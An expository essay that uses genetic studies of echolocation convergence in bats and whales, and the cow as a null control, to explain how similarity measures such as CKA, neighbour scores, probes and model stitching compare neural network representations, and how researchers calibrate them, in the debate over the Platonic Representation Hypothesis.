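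Shen, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Parallel Evolution of Auditory Genes for Echolocation in Bats and Toothed Whales*, examined three hearing genes besides prestin, two that work in the sensory hairs and one that helps pass the signal to the nerve. But *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*, a review of bat senses, lists 12 hearing genes from which other researchers recovered the accepted family tree of bats, and it warns that convergence strong enough to distort such a tree is rare. All these studies covered only genes already known to matter for hearing, so they couldn't show how unusual the similarities were.

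### The claim of convergence across the genome

Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues (2013), in *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, extended the search to 2,326 genes, with 805,053 amino acid positions compared across 22 mammals. Instead of counting matching changes directly, they asked how well each position fitted two family trees. One was the accepted tree, and the other was a false tree that put the echolocating bats and the bottlenose dolphin in a group of their own. Their measure was

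ΔSSLS = ln *L*(accepted tree) − ln *L*(false tree),

where *L* is the probability of the observed amino acids if that tree were true. A negative value means that the false tree fits better.

Averaged over each gene, the measure supported the false tree in 392 of the 2,326 genes, and prestin ranked 22nd overall. The 21 genes linked to hearing or deafness supported the false tree more strongly than randomly drawn genes did (*P* < 0.05), and 75 vision genes showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. Parker and colleagues concluded that convergence was widespread in the genome and that natural selection often drove it. Science News' *Many genes in dolphins and bats evolved in the same way* reported that dozens of genes had changed in the same way, but noted that some scientists had criticised the study.

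However, when Parker and colleagues looked for a relationship between selection and their measure, 59 genes fitted adaptive convergence between bats and dolphins, while 212 fitted adaptive divergence.

### The cow as a control

Thomas and Hahn (2015), in *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data*, raised two objections. First, ΔSSLS doesn't measure convergence. It can turn negative because two species changed the same position to different amino acids, or because scattered changes elsewhere in the tree happen to favour the false grouping. They used the original data to reconstruct the ancestral sequences for the 117 genes that Parker and colleagues had ranked highest. In 11 genes, the dolphin shared a matching change with one branch of echolocating bats, and in 2 with the other branch. In no gene did the dolphin share a matching change with all the echolocating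 bats.

The second objection was that Parker and colleagues had not compared the echolocators with a similar pair of species that don't echolocate. Across thousands of genes, many changes will match by coincidence, even without any shared pressure. If the same position changes in two lineages, and each change is to one of the 19 alternative amino acids at random, the two will match about one time in 19. The real rate is probably higher, since some substitutions are easier to make or less harmful than others.

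Thomas and Hahn therefore counted matching changes directly, in 6,400 genes from nine mammals. They compared a microbat (an echolocating bat, in this case the little brown bat) with the dolphin and with the cow, which does not echolocate. The cow is the dolphin's closest relative in the family tree that Parker and colleagues used. The lineage leading to cows and dolphins split from that of bats before the two separated, so both have had the same time to accumulate coincidental matches with the microbat. If echolocation had caused widespread convergence, the dolphin should share more matching changes with the microbat than the cow does.

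| | Microbat and dolphin | Microbat and cow |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with at least one matching change | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Of these, genes with signs of positive selection in both species | 91 (7%) | 157 (8%) |
| Sensory genes with at least one matching change | 22 | 22 |

The cow shares more matching changes with the microbat than the dolphin does. This may be because the cow's lineage has changed more than the dolphin's, since a lineage that changes more will match another more often by accident. Thomas and Hahn allowed for this by also counting divergent changes, where both species changed at the same position but ended up with different amino acids. Across all pairs of the nine mammals, the two counts were closely correlated (*R*² = 0.88), and the microbat and dolphin had no more matching changes than this relationship predicts.

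Of the 1,372 genes with matching changes in microbat and dolphin, 738 also had matching changes in microbat and cow, perhaps because these genes evolve quickly in all mammals. Only 14 genes had matching changes in the echolocating pair alone, and none of them has a known sensory function.

The equal counts of sensory genes are a little less conclusive than they look because the cow pair, the control, has more matching genes overall. Sensory genes make up 1.6% of the matching genes in the echolocators and 1.1% in the control. A difference that small could easily be chance, but there could still be a modest effect in hearing that a whole-genome count would miss.

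A separate 2015 study reached the same conclusion. According to Thomas and Hahn, Zou and Zhang found the same distribution of ΔSSLS between echolocating bats and the cow as Parker and colleagues had reported between echolocators. The original method would therefore have detected just as much convergence between these bats and cows, even though cows don't echolocate.

Later evidence was not entirely consistent. *Evolutionary Basis of High-Frequency Hearing in the Cochleae of Echolocators* (2019) found stronger signals of convergence between echolocating species than between equally distant controls in every comparison. But the genes involved weren't concentrated in any category related to hearing, so the difference is hard to attribute to echolocation.

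None of this weakens the evidence from prestin, because a genome-wide total of 1,372 could include a few changes that matter a great deal for echolocation and still be no larger than the total for a cow.

### A smaller result that survived its controls

Marcovitz, Turakhia and colleagues asked whether the matching changes in echolocators are concentrated in genes with a particular function, rather than whether echolocators have more matching changes in total. Their 2017 preprint, *A novel unbiased test for molecular convergent evolution*, led to a journal paper in 2019. They examined nearly 3 million amino acid positions in 6,719 genes. These positions rarely change in mammals, and a change there is more likely to have an effect. They then tested 4,300 functions, using records of what goes wrong when each gene mutates.

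Echolocating bats and toothed whales shared 770 matching changes, a total that was again within the range of the controls. When Marcovitz and colleagues replaced the bats with fruit bats, the whales with hoofed mammals, or both, they found between 701 and 770.

The functions did differ between the echolocators and the control pairs. For the echolocators, the top-ranked function was degeneration of the cochlear ganglion, the nerve cells that carry signals from the cochlea towards the brain. It accounted for 25 matching changes in 18 genes, with a *q*-value (a *P*-value corrected for testing thousands of functions) of 0.0024. None of the three control pairs had a significant concentration in any function. According to Stanford's own account of the work, *Scientists uncover genetic similarities among species that use sound to navigate* (Conger, 2019), only 2 of the 25 changes had turned up in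 earlier echolocation studies.

Marcovitz and colleagues also considered whether matching changes could gather in one set of genes through decay. When animals stop needing an ability, the genes behind it can accumulate mutations freely, and some of those mutations will match by chance. The group tested this on three kinds of burrowing mammal with reduced vision. Every pair had an excess of matching changes in vision genes, but also an even clearer excess of changes to different amino acids at the same positions, which suggests decay rather than adaptation. The cochlear ganglion genes of echolocators had no such excess of divergent changes.

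This makes it fairly likely that some hearing genes converged. But the 25 changes are about 3% of the 770, and the test doesn't show what each change does. The hoofed mammals are also an imperfect control, since they differ from dolphins in much more than echolocation. A baleen whale such as the humpback would be a stricter control, because it also lives in the sea but doesn't echolocate. Conger notes that complete genomes of such whales weren't available at the time.

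Researchers have also linked these changes to muscle function. Allard and Kumar describe a study limited to substitutions with large chemical effects at positions that rarely change. These substitutions were concentrated in genes for fast-twitch muscle, but not in hearing genes. Fast muscles would make sense for an animal that has to produce 160 calls a second, though the different result also shows how much the findings depend on which changes researchers count.

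### Looking beyond identical changes

More recent studies have tried other ways to separate the signal from coincidence. Allard and colleagues used machine learning on 14,509 proteins. They paired a microbat with a fruit bat and a dolphin with a sheep, relatives that don't echolocate, and fitted statistical models to tell the echolocators from their partners. Each protein position a model used added a penalty, so the models kept only the most informative positions. Proteins involved in perceiving sound were much more common among the 100 highest-ranking proteins than chance would predict (adjusted *P* < 0.0001), and prestin ranked near the top.

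As a control, Allard and colleagues swapped the labels in one pair, which grouped the dolphin with the fruit bat as if they shared a trait. The concentration of hearing genes disappeared. The swap removed only the supposed convergence, since the species and sequences stayed the same. But with just two pairs, they had no independent echolocators left to test the models' predictions. They could do that for grasses, where a type of photosynthesis has evolved many times, and their best model correctly identified 36 of the 37 remaining species that have it.

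Chen and Zou looked for amino acid changes that are chemically similar but not identical. At one position in *PIEZO2*, a gene mice need to hear ultrasound, echolocating bats mostly have glycine and toothed whales have alanine. Both are small amino acids, while other mammals have the larger valine.

When Chen and Zou replaced the toothed whales with cattle and their relatives as a control, they again found more genes with excess convergence than in the real comparison. But none of the 51 functional categories specific to their method in echolocators reappeared in the control. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two short lists drawn from thousands of categories often don't overlap anyway, and Chen and Zou used a looser statistical threshold for echolocation than for their other cases.

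*Researchers Reveal Complex Sequence Basis for Adaptive Convergent Evolution of Protein Functions* (Institute of Zoology, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) describes a method that compares whole proteins rather than individual positions. The researchers feed the proteins into a language model trained on protein sequences and compare the resulting embeddings, which can reflect similarities in features such as three-dimensional structure even where the sequences differ. Between bats and toothed whales, the method identified both known and new candidate genes.

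Berger, Stoilova and colleagues (2026) provide a broader check on the approach in *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time*, which compares 86 species of jellyfish and their relatives, a group that has evolved eyes repeatedly. In nearly all of the 9,194 gene families they examined, they found matching changes that natural selection seems to have favoured. But pairs of species that had evolved eyes separately had no more of these changes than other pairs. Genes linked to eyes were somewhat more common among the matches in species with eyes, but they often converged in eyeless species too.

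Comparing against a cow or an eyeless jellyfish controls for chance and for convergence caused by diet, disease and other pressures unrelated to the trait. Bats and whales can both echolocate without having converged in most of the parts that make it possible. Their 1,372 matching genes mean little without the cow's 1,951 as a null baseline, and similarity scores for neural networks need such a baseline too.

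## How can one tell that two networks hold the same representation?

Unit 12 in one network need not correspond to unit 12 in another, so researchers compare how each network relates inputs to one another. They also test what a simple added component can do with a representation, such as read a property from it or pass it to another network. Four methods are common, and each ignores some differences between networks, so two networks can match on one method and differ on another.

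### Comparing the similarities among inputs

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two tables of similarities. One runs the same *n* inputs through both networks and subtracts each network's average vector from all its vectors. For every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, one then takes the dot product of their two vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results). This gives a table *K* for the first network and a table *L* for the second, and

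CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs. The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional.

Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change its CKA with another representation, but stretching it along one direction does, even though the next layer could easily undo the stretch. Coordinates that carry no useful information also affect CKA. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, although all the useful information is still there.

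The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues used for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, considers only which inputs are close together. For each input *i*, one finds the *k* nearest other inputs in the first network, *N*₁(*i*), and in the second, *N*₂(*i*), and counts how many the two sets share:

score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / *k*.

The score ignores how far away the neighbours are, and it ignores how the network arranges everything beyond them.

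Suppose three invented models each encode a word as a single number, and take *k* = 1.

| Word | Model A: position, nearest word | Model B: position, nearest word | Model C: position, nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0, wolf | 0, cat | 0, wolf |
| wolf | 1, dog | 3, cat | 1, dog |
| cat | 3, wolf | 1, dog | 3, wolf |
| car | 20, truck | 20, truck | 20, truck |
| truck | 21, car | 21, car | 21, car |
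| bus | 23, truck | 23, truck | 200, truck |

Models A and B agree on the nearest neighbour of all three vehicles but of none of the animals, so their neighbour score is 3/6 = 0.5. With one number per word, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, here 0.99. The large gap between animals and vehicles dominates the calculation, so swapping wolf and cat hardly changes the result. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in models A and C, so their neighbour score is 1, but the distant position of bus lowers their CKA to 0.38.

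*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) calls measures like CKA cardinal, because they depend on the size of distances, and neighbour scores ordinal, because they depend only on the order of distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a distortion that changes all the distances but keeps their order can lower CKA without changing any neighbour set.

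The neighbour score also depends on *k* and on the size of the collection, *n*. With *k* = 2, models A and B score a perfect 1, because the two nearest words to any animal are the other two animals. In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged a collection of 1,024 images to about a million, the average similarity between an image and its ten nearest neighbours in one image model rose from 0.72 to 0.89. The same *k* is therefore a finer test in a larger collection. Shi and colleagues found that median scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 differed by no more than 4% when *k*/*n* was the same, so it makes more sense to fix that ratio than to fix *k*.

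### Reading out and swapping in

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's representation without changing the network. If a probe can predict from a model's number embeddings whether a number is even, the embeddings contain that information in an accessible form. The probe doesn't measure anything else about the representation, including whether the network uses the property, so two networks can pass the same probe even if their representations are arranged quite differently. Bansal and colleagues also consider probes a poor way to compare early layers, because even in a good early layer the classes are not yet easy to separate with a linear rule.

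Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of it in 2015. Researchers take the first layers of network *B* and the last layers of network *A*, freeze both, and train a simple map *s* between them, usually a linear one. The stitching penalty is

min over *s* of *L*(*A*_last ∘ *s* ∘ *B*_first) − *L*(*A*),

where *L* is the loss or error rate and ∘ means that the output of the part on the right goes into the part on the left. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that *A* makes at most that many more errors with *B*'s first layers in place of its own. It can be negative if *B*'s layers are better, and it can differ depending on which network comes first.

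Stitching ignores any difference that the map can undo and any information that the last layers don't need, so it is much more lenient than CKA. When Bansal and colleagues stitched image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the error rose by at most 3 percentage points, while CKA for such pairs varied and could be as low as 0. They took this as evidence that stitching detects a real similarity that CKA misses.

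Later work suggests that stitching may also detect similarity where there is none. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into networks trained on handwritten digits or photographs, and succeeded even with clustered random noise. This is probably because the map learns from the correct answers. If the noise comes in distinct clusters, the map only has to send each cluster to a place that the last layers already assign to the right class. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of another. They suspected that the map was producing a representation that worked but differed from the one the receiving layer normally gets.

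One remedy is to train the map to reproduce *A*'s own representation instead of the correct answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this because it found that maps trained on the task can fail to identify corresponding layers in two networks of the same design. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching is too strict, since it penalises differences that would not affect the later layers. It instead trains the map so that activity in the later layers resembles their normal activity. With the usual method, a low penalty is good evidence that two representations are compatible but rather weak evidence that they are the same.

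### Why wide and deep networks look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated representations can have a high CKA. Suppose each network encodes each of *n* inputs as *d* random numbers with a variance of 1, independently of the other network. The numerator of CKA can be written as a sum of squared covariances, one for each pairing of a coordinate in the first network with a coordinate in the second. Each squared covariance averages 1/(*n* − 1) by chance, rather than 0, because squares can't cancel out. The *d*² pairings therefore add up to about *d*²/(*n* − 1). The denominator is about *d* when there are many more inputs than coordinates, so the two unrelated networks have a CKA of roughly *d*/*n*.

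With 100 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, unrelated networks would thus score about 0.1. As *d* grows well beyond *n*, the score approaches 1. Random vectors with very many coordinates are nearly perpendicular to each other, so both tables have large entries where an input is compared with itself and entries near zero elsewhere, which makes the tables match. This matters in practice because the image and language models in tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis have *d*/*n* ratios from 0.19 to 8.

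The same bias affects networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues also show mathematically that when two representations share a signal that gives a true CKA well below 1, the measured value still approaches 1 as the networks get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random numbers are a good guide to real networks, whose representations are highly structured. They suggest that extra width lets a network store its features in more nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces interference between features and makes the representations more alike. On this account, part of the rise in CKA with width is real. They may be right about that part, but it doesn't remove the need for a correction. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA when inputs are paired at random,

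√(*P*₁*P*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions (low if the vectors vary mostly along a few directions, however many coordinates they have). The formula holds for any two fixed sets of vectors, whether or not they look random.

The neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If each network's *k* neighbours are drawn independently and at random from the *n* − 1 other inputs, each of the first network's neighbours has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among the second's, so the expected score is also *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width. For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, that is about 0.01. In the six-word example it is 1/5, so the score of 0.5 for models A and B is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

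Depth can inflate similarity scores in a different way. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 and 32 layers have 384 such pairs, and the highest of 384 chance scores will be well above a typical one. Gröger and colleagues demonstrated this with invented models whose layers contained only random numbers. The best CKA was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. This bias adds to the bias from width and also affects the best neighbour score. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw scores may rise with size even if the models are not becoming more alike.

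### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring the chance score directly. For one pair of layers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the score *s* for the two networks on *n* matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the second network's vectors, so that its vector for "dog" might now stand opposite the first network's vector for "bus". Each network's own arrangement stays as it was, and only the correspondence between them is lost. Compute the score again.
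3. Repeat the shuffle *K* times. The recommended number is at least 200.
4. Put *s* and the *K* shuffled scores in order, and find the threshold τ that only a small share α of them exceed, usually 5%. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
5. Rescale the observed score:

*s*_cal = max( (*s* − τ) / (*s*_max − τ), 0 ),

where *s*_max is the highest possible score, which is 1 for both CKA and the neighbour score.

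A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5. Any score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1.

When the result is the best match among many layers, the shuffled scores have to go through the same selection. Each shuffle applies one new order to all layers of the second network, recomputes the score for every layer pair and keeps the highest. The threshold comes from these highest scores. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best does not work, because the picking inflates the result.

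On unrelated random data, the calibrated scores stayed at 0 across all the widths and depths that Gröger and colleagues tried. They also compared image models from the same family that differed only in width, using the same 1,024 images each time. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88, so the correction adapts to real networks too.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which fails if a collection contains a dozen photographs of each object. The shuffles then have to take those groups into account. Shi and colleagues raise a more serious problem with the best-layer version, which is that the threshold tends to depend on the layers with the highest effective dimension, and these need not be the layers that match best. Suppose one pair of models has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger pair has a best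 score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40. Calibration changes the scores to 0.38 and 0.25, which reverses their order. The reversal may be a fair correction, or it may only reflect one layer that has little to do with the match. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem with a debiased form of CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself and has an expected score of 0 for shuffled inputs at every layer.

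### Stricter controls

Shuffling tests only whether the two networks' responses are related at all, and they can be related just because both networks receive the same inputs. Two photographs that differ greatly in brightness, for example, may end up far apart in both networks, whatever either has learned. In the genetic studies of echolocation, the cow was informative because it was a real mammal that doesn't echolocate. A scrambled genome would have been a much weaker control. An untrained network, or one trained on a different task, is a closer equivalent to the cow than shuffled responses are.

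| Control | What a score well above it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | The networks respond to the same inputs in related ways | Whether training has anything to do with it |
| Untrained network of the same design | Training contributes to the likeness | Whether the data, the task or the training method is responsible |
| Network trained on another task | The likeness depends on what the networks were trained for | Whether the task or the data matters, if both differ |

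An untrained control matters more for some similarity measures than for others. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared three trained image networks with untrained ones of the same design and found a debiased CKA of only 0.01 to 0.06, while trained networks of different designs scored 0.36 to 0.54 with each other. By Bures similarity, another measure, one of the trained networks scored 0.38 with its untrained counterpart, a score that would look meaningful without the control.

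Comparison with an untrained network is at least as important for probes. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested networks that process brain-wave recordings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, a probe scored 0.79 with a trained network and 0.69 with an untrained one that had the same design and random weights. On another, the untrained network did better, with 0.67 against 0.57. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network learned the property, since random layers can preserve much of the information already in the signal.

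Comparisons with brains have the same weakness, because untrained networks can score well on them too. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained image network matched the first visual area of the human brain better than a trained one when the images were 224 pixels across, but not when they were 32 pixels across, the size used in training. An untrained control is therefore fair only under conditions that also suit the trained network. Training clearly mattered in *Reason to Play* (2026), which compared language models with the brain activity of people playing video games. The trained models predicted that activity more than six times as well as untrained models of the same design.

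Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, combined several controls. For each of 162 image models, they broke down the similarities among its representations of 22,248 photographs into 50 dimensions, then scored how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models. They set the zero point by shuffling the images. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale, while the most widely shared dimension reached 0.54. They also estimated a ceiling by repeating the analysis on the same model, which typically gave an agreement of 0.84. The score of 0.54 is about 64% of that ceiling, and without this comparison it could look like a failure to converge.

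A network trained on another task is the closest equivalent of the cow, but a high score for this control is harder to interpret. Both tasks may require a network to detect edges, so the similarity may be real but not specific to either task. Or the measure may be too lenient, as the success of clustered noise suggests for stitching. A score can also look high because guessing already does well. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) stitched a network trained on everyday photographs into one trained to recognise attributes of faces. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, which is about 88% of the face network's own accuracy.

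Ideally, the control would differ from the networks being studied in only one way. If two language models encode numbers similarly, the control could be a third model with the same design, tokenizer and amount of training, but trained on text that lacks the regularity thought to cause the similarity.

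## Do models trained on different data come to arrange inputs alike?

Networks trained on the same data may agree only because they learned the same quirks of that data. If nearly every dog in a collection of photographs is on grass, for example, two networks trained on it may both place dogs near meadows. Comparing networks trained on different data is therefore a better test.

Vision models trained on different data often still arrange inputs alike. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show objects, to one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, though stitching is a lenient test. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and dataset. Models that performed well on more of a standard set of visual tasks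 had higher neighbour scores with each other, while the weaker models varied more.

Two different collections of photographs have much in common, since people took both with cameras and usually pointed them at something interesting. Comparing a language model with a vision model is a harder test, because a model trained only on text can't have learned photographers' habits of lighting and framing. But even if the language model arranges captions the way the vision model arranges the matching photographs, the similarity could come from people's choices about what to write about and photograph rather than from the physical world itself. Much of that text and many of those photographs also end up on the same web pages.

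### Captions against photographs

Comparing models trained on different kinds of data is central to Huh and colleagues' case for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reason that a photograph and its caption record the same event, so models that learn enough from either kind of record should arrive at the same statistical model of the underlying events. The hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

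The test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Each vision model encoded the images, and each language model encoded the captions. Huh and colleagues treated each image and its caption as the same item, computed the neighbour score with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers, and kept the highest score.

The language models came from families such as BLOOM and LLaMA, each in several sizes. Some of the vision models had learned to label photographs, and others to fill in hidden patches of images. DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, and CLIP had learned to match images with captions. Huh and colleagues ranked the language models by how well each one predicted a sample of web text.

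Language models that were better at prediction had higher neighbour scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. CLIP scored higher than the other vision models, as expected given its training on captions, and lost some of that advantage after further training on image labels alone. Language models that matched DINOv2 more closely also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

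However, the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

Short captions may be part of the reason image and language models don't match more closely. Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions, and found that the longer versions gave a better match. They also found that images and text lead to much the same arrangement of colours. They built one map of colours from how often colours occur together in images, and others from language models trained on text. Both kinds roughly reproduced people's judgements of how similar colours are.

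Huh and colleagues suggest that two representations can agree only up to the information that both kinds of input contain. To illustrate this limit, they ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### After correcting for model size

The more capable models in this experiment were usually wider and deeper, and greater width and depth can raise a similarity score by themselves. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the same 1,024 items with 204 pairs of models, calibrating every score against shuffled inputs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

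After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation can be rotated onto another. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, rather than on the arrangement as a whole. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

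The models agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how close they are. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Results for video models were similar. For the larger video models, the neighbour score rose with the capability of the language model, while CKA showed no such trend.

For linear CKA, a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one, so the claim that global convergence "largely disappears" is a little strong. Gröger and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, not a refutation. Two models can agree on neighbours and little else, although any two that agree on the whole arrangement must also agree on neighbours.

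### What happens in a larger collection

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbour result shows convergence. If the query is a photograph of a sports car seen from the side, a small collection may contain only a few vehicles, so those are the nearest neighbours in both models. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's can be captions about the same model of car. Both are reasonable matches, but they are different items, so the score falls. The high score in the small collection shows that both models group vehicles together, but it is little evidence of how they arrange cars within that group.

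To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections, mainly with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. At *k* = 10, the neighbour score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A large collection does not always produce a low score, since pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA or two vision models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

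A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, because chance agreement on ten items out of 15 million is almost zero. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance shows only partial agreement. The score was stable when they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection as it grew. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, enough to include vehicles of every sort. The original experiment's ten neighbours out of 1,024 were also about 1%. On this account, both the original experiment and the calibrated one measured agreement on broad categories.

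The link with capability also depends on scale. Among a million Wikipedia items, better language models no longer matched DINOv2 more closely when *k* was 10, but they did when *k* was 1% of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues then checked whether the trend continued in newer language models, using the original 1,024 items and an expanded set of 55 models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models improved without matching DINOv2 much better. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by performance on HellaSwag or prediction of Wikipedia text. Those measures are closer to what language models are trained to do, but recent models are close to the maximum score on some of them. The comparison also used only four versions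 of DINOv2 as its vision models, so it doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

### Would better captions close the gap?

If the gap exists only because captions leave things out, it should shrink as captions get longer. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model describe ImageNet images in up to 500 words. They compared models using CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. They used the agreement between two good vision models as a ceiling.

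Longer descriptions increased agreement between language and vision models up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then, agreement had reached 83 to 92% of the ceiling in CKA but only 51 to 58% in RSA. CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the items vary most, while RSA takes the order of all the distances into account. Keeping only the three strongest directions gave an RSA of 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Each model orders items consistently along the weaker directions, so these aren't noise, but language and vision models order the items differently.

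Koepke and colleagues conclude that both models encode fine detail but organise it in different ways. This is plausible, but the improvement may also stop because the later words of a long description say little about what a vision model responds to, such as the exact texture of a coat or the angle of a head.

The results within categories are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. When Koepke and colleagues compared only images of the same category, agreement reached 77 to 85% of the ceiling. When they compared the averages of whole categories, agreement was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 found for the least similar pair of vision models. If the disagreement were mainly about details within a category, one would expect these percentages to differ more.

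### Two replies in autumn 2026

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared the neighbour score with CKA. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The comparison lacks a global measure that ignores distances.

You et al. compared models using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items without forming a loop. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. They conclude that models share some global structure as well as their local neighbourhoods.

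They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. Each shared link counts for

*w* = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / τ),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two models, after scaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, the models kept 83% of their original tree score. At τ = 0.1 they kept 35%, and at τ = 0.01 about 6%. The neighbour score, with the same weighting, fell almost identically.

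The last figure sounds worse than it is because, at τ = 0.01, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match. Any imperfect agreement would therefore score badly, and You and colleagues acknowledge that a fall is expected. Their better evidence is that scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, which suggests that larger models aren't getting much closer to agreeing on distances.

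In October 2026, Shi and colleagues questioned parts of all these results. They pointed out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The remaining links still matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this part of the overlap grows with model size. The spanning tree is therefore good evidence that the models share some global structure, but it only weakly supports global convergence.

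Their second objection is that calibrating the best match among many layers can distort the CKA trend. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and the best CKA score in four model families, averaged over the vision models.

| Language-model family | Correlation with size, raw CKA | Correlation with size, calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
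| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed the trend, or most of it, in two families, reversed it in a third and left it nearly intact in Pythia. When Shi and colleagues chose a layer in advance, either the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right, but that isn't evidence that it occurs. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable correlation.

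The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing representations. When Shi and colleagues did the same at the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the neighbour score rose with model size (a correlation of 0.84), but it fell when they only scaled the vectors to equal length (−0.92). The neighbour score is the measure that had held up after calibration, so this is a reason for caution about the one trend that most of these researchers accept.

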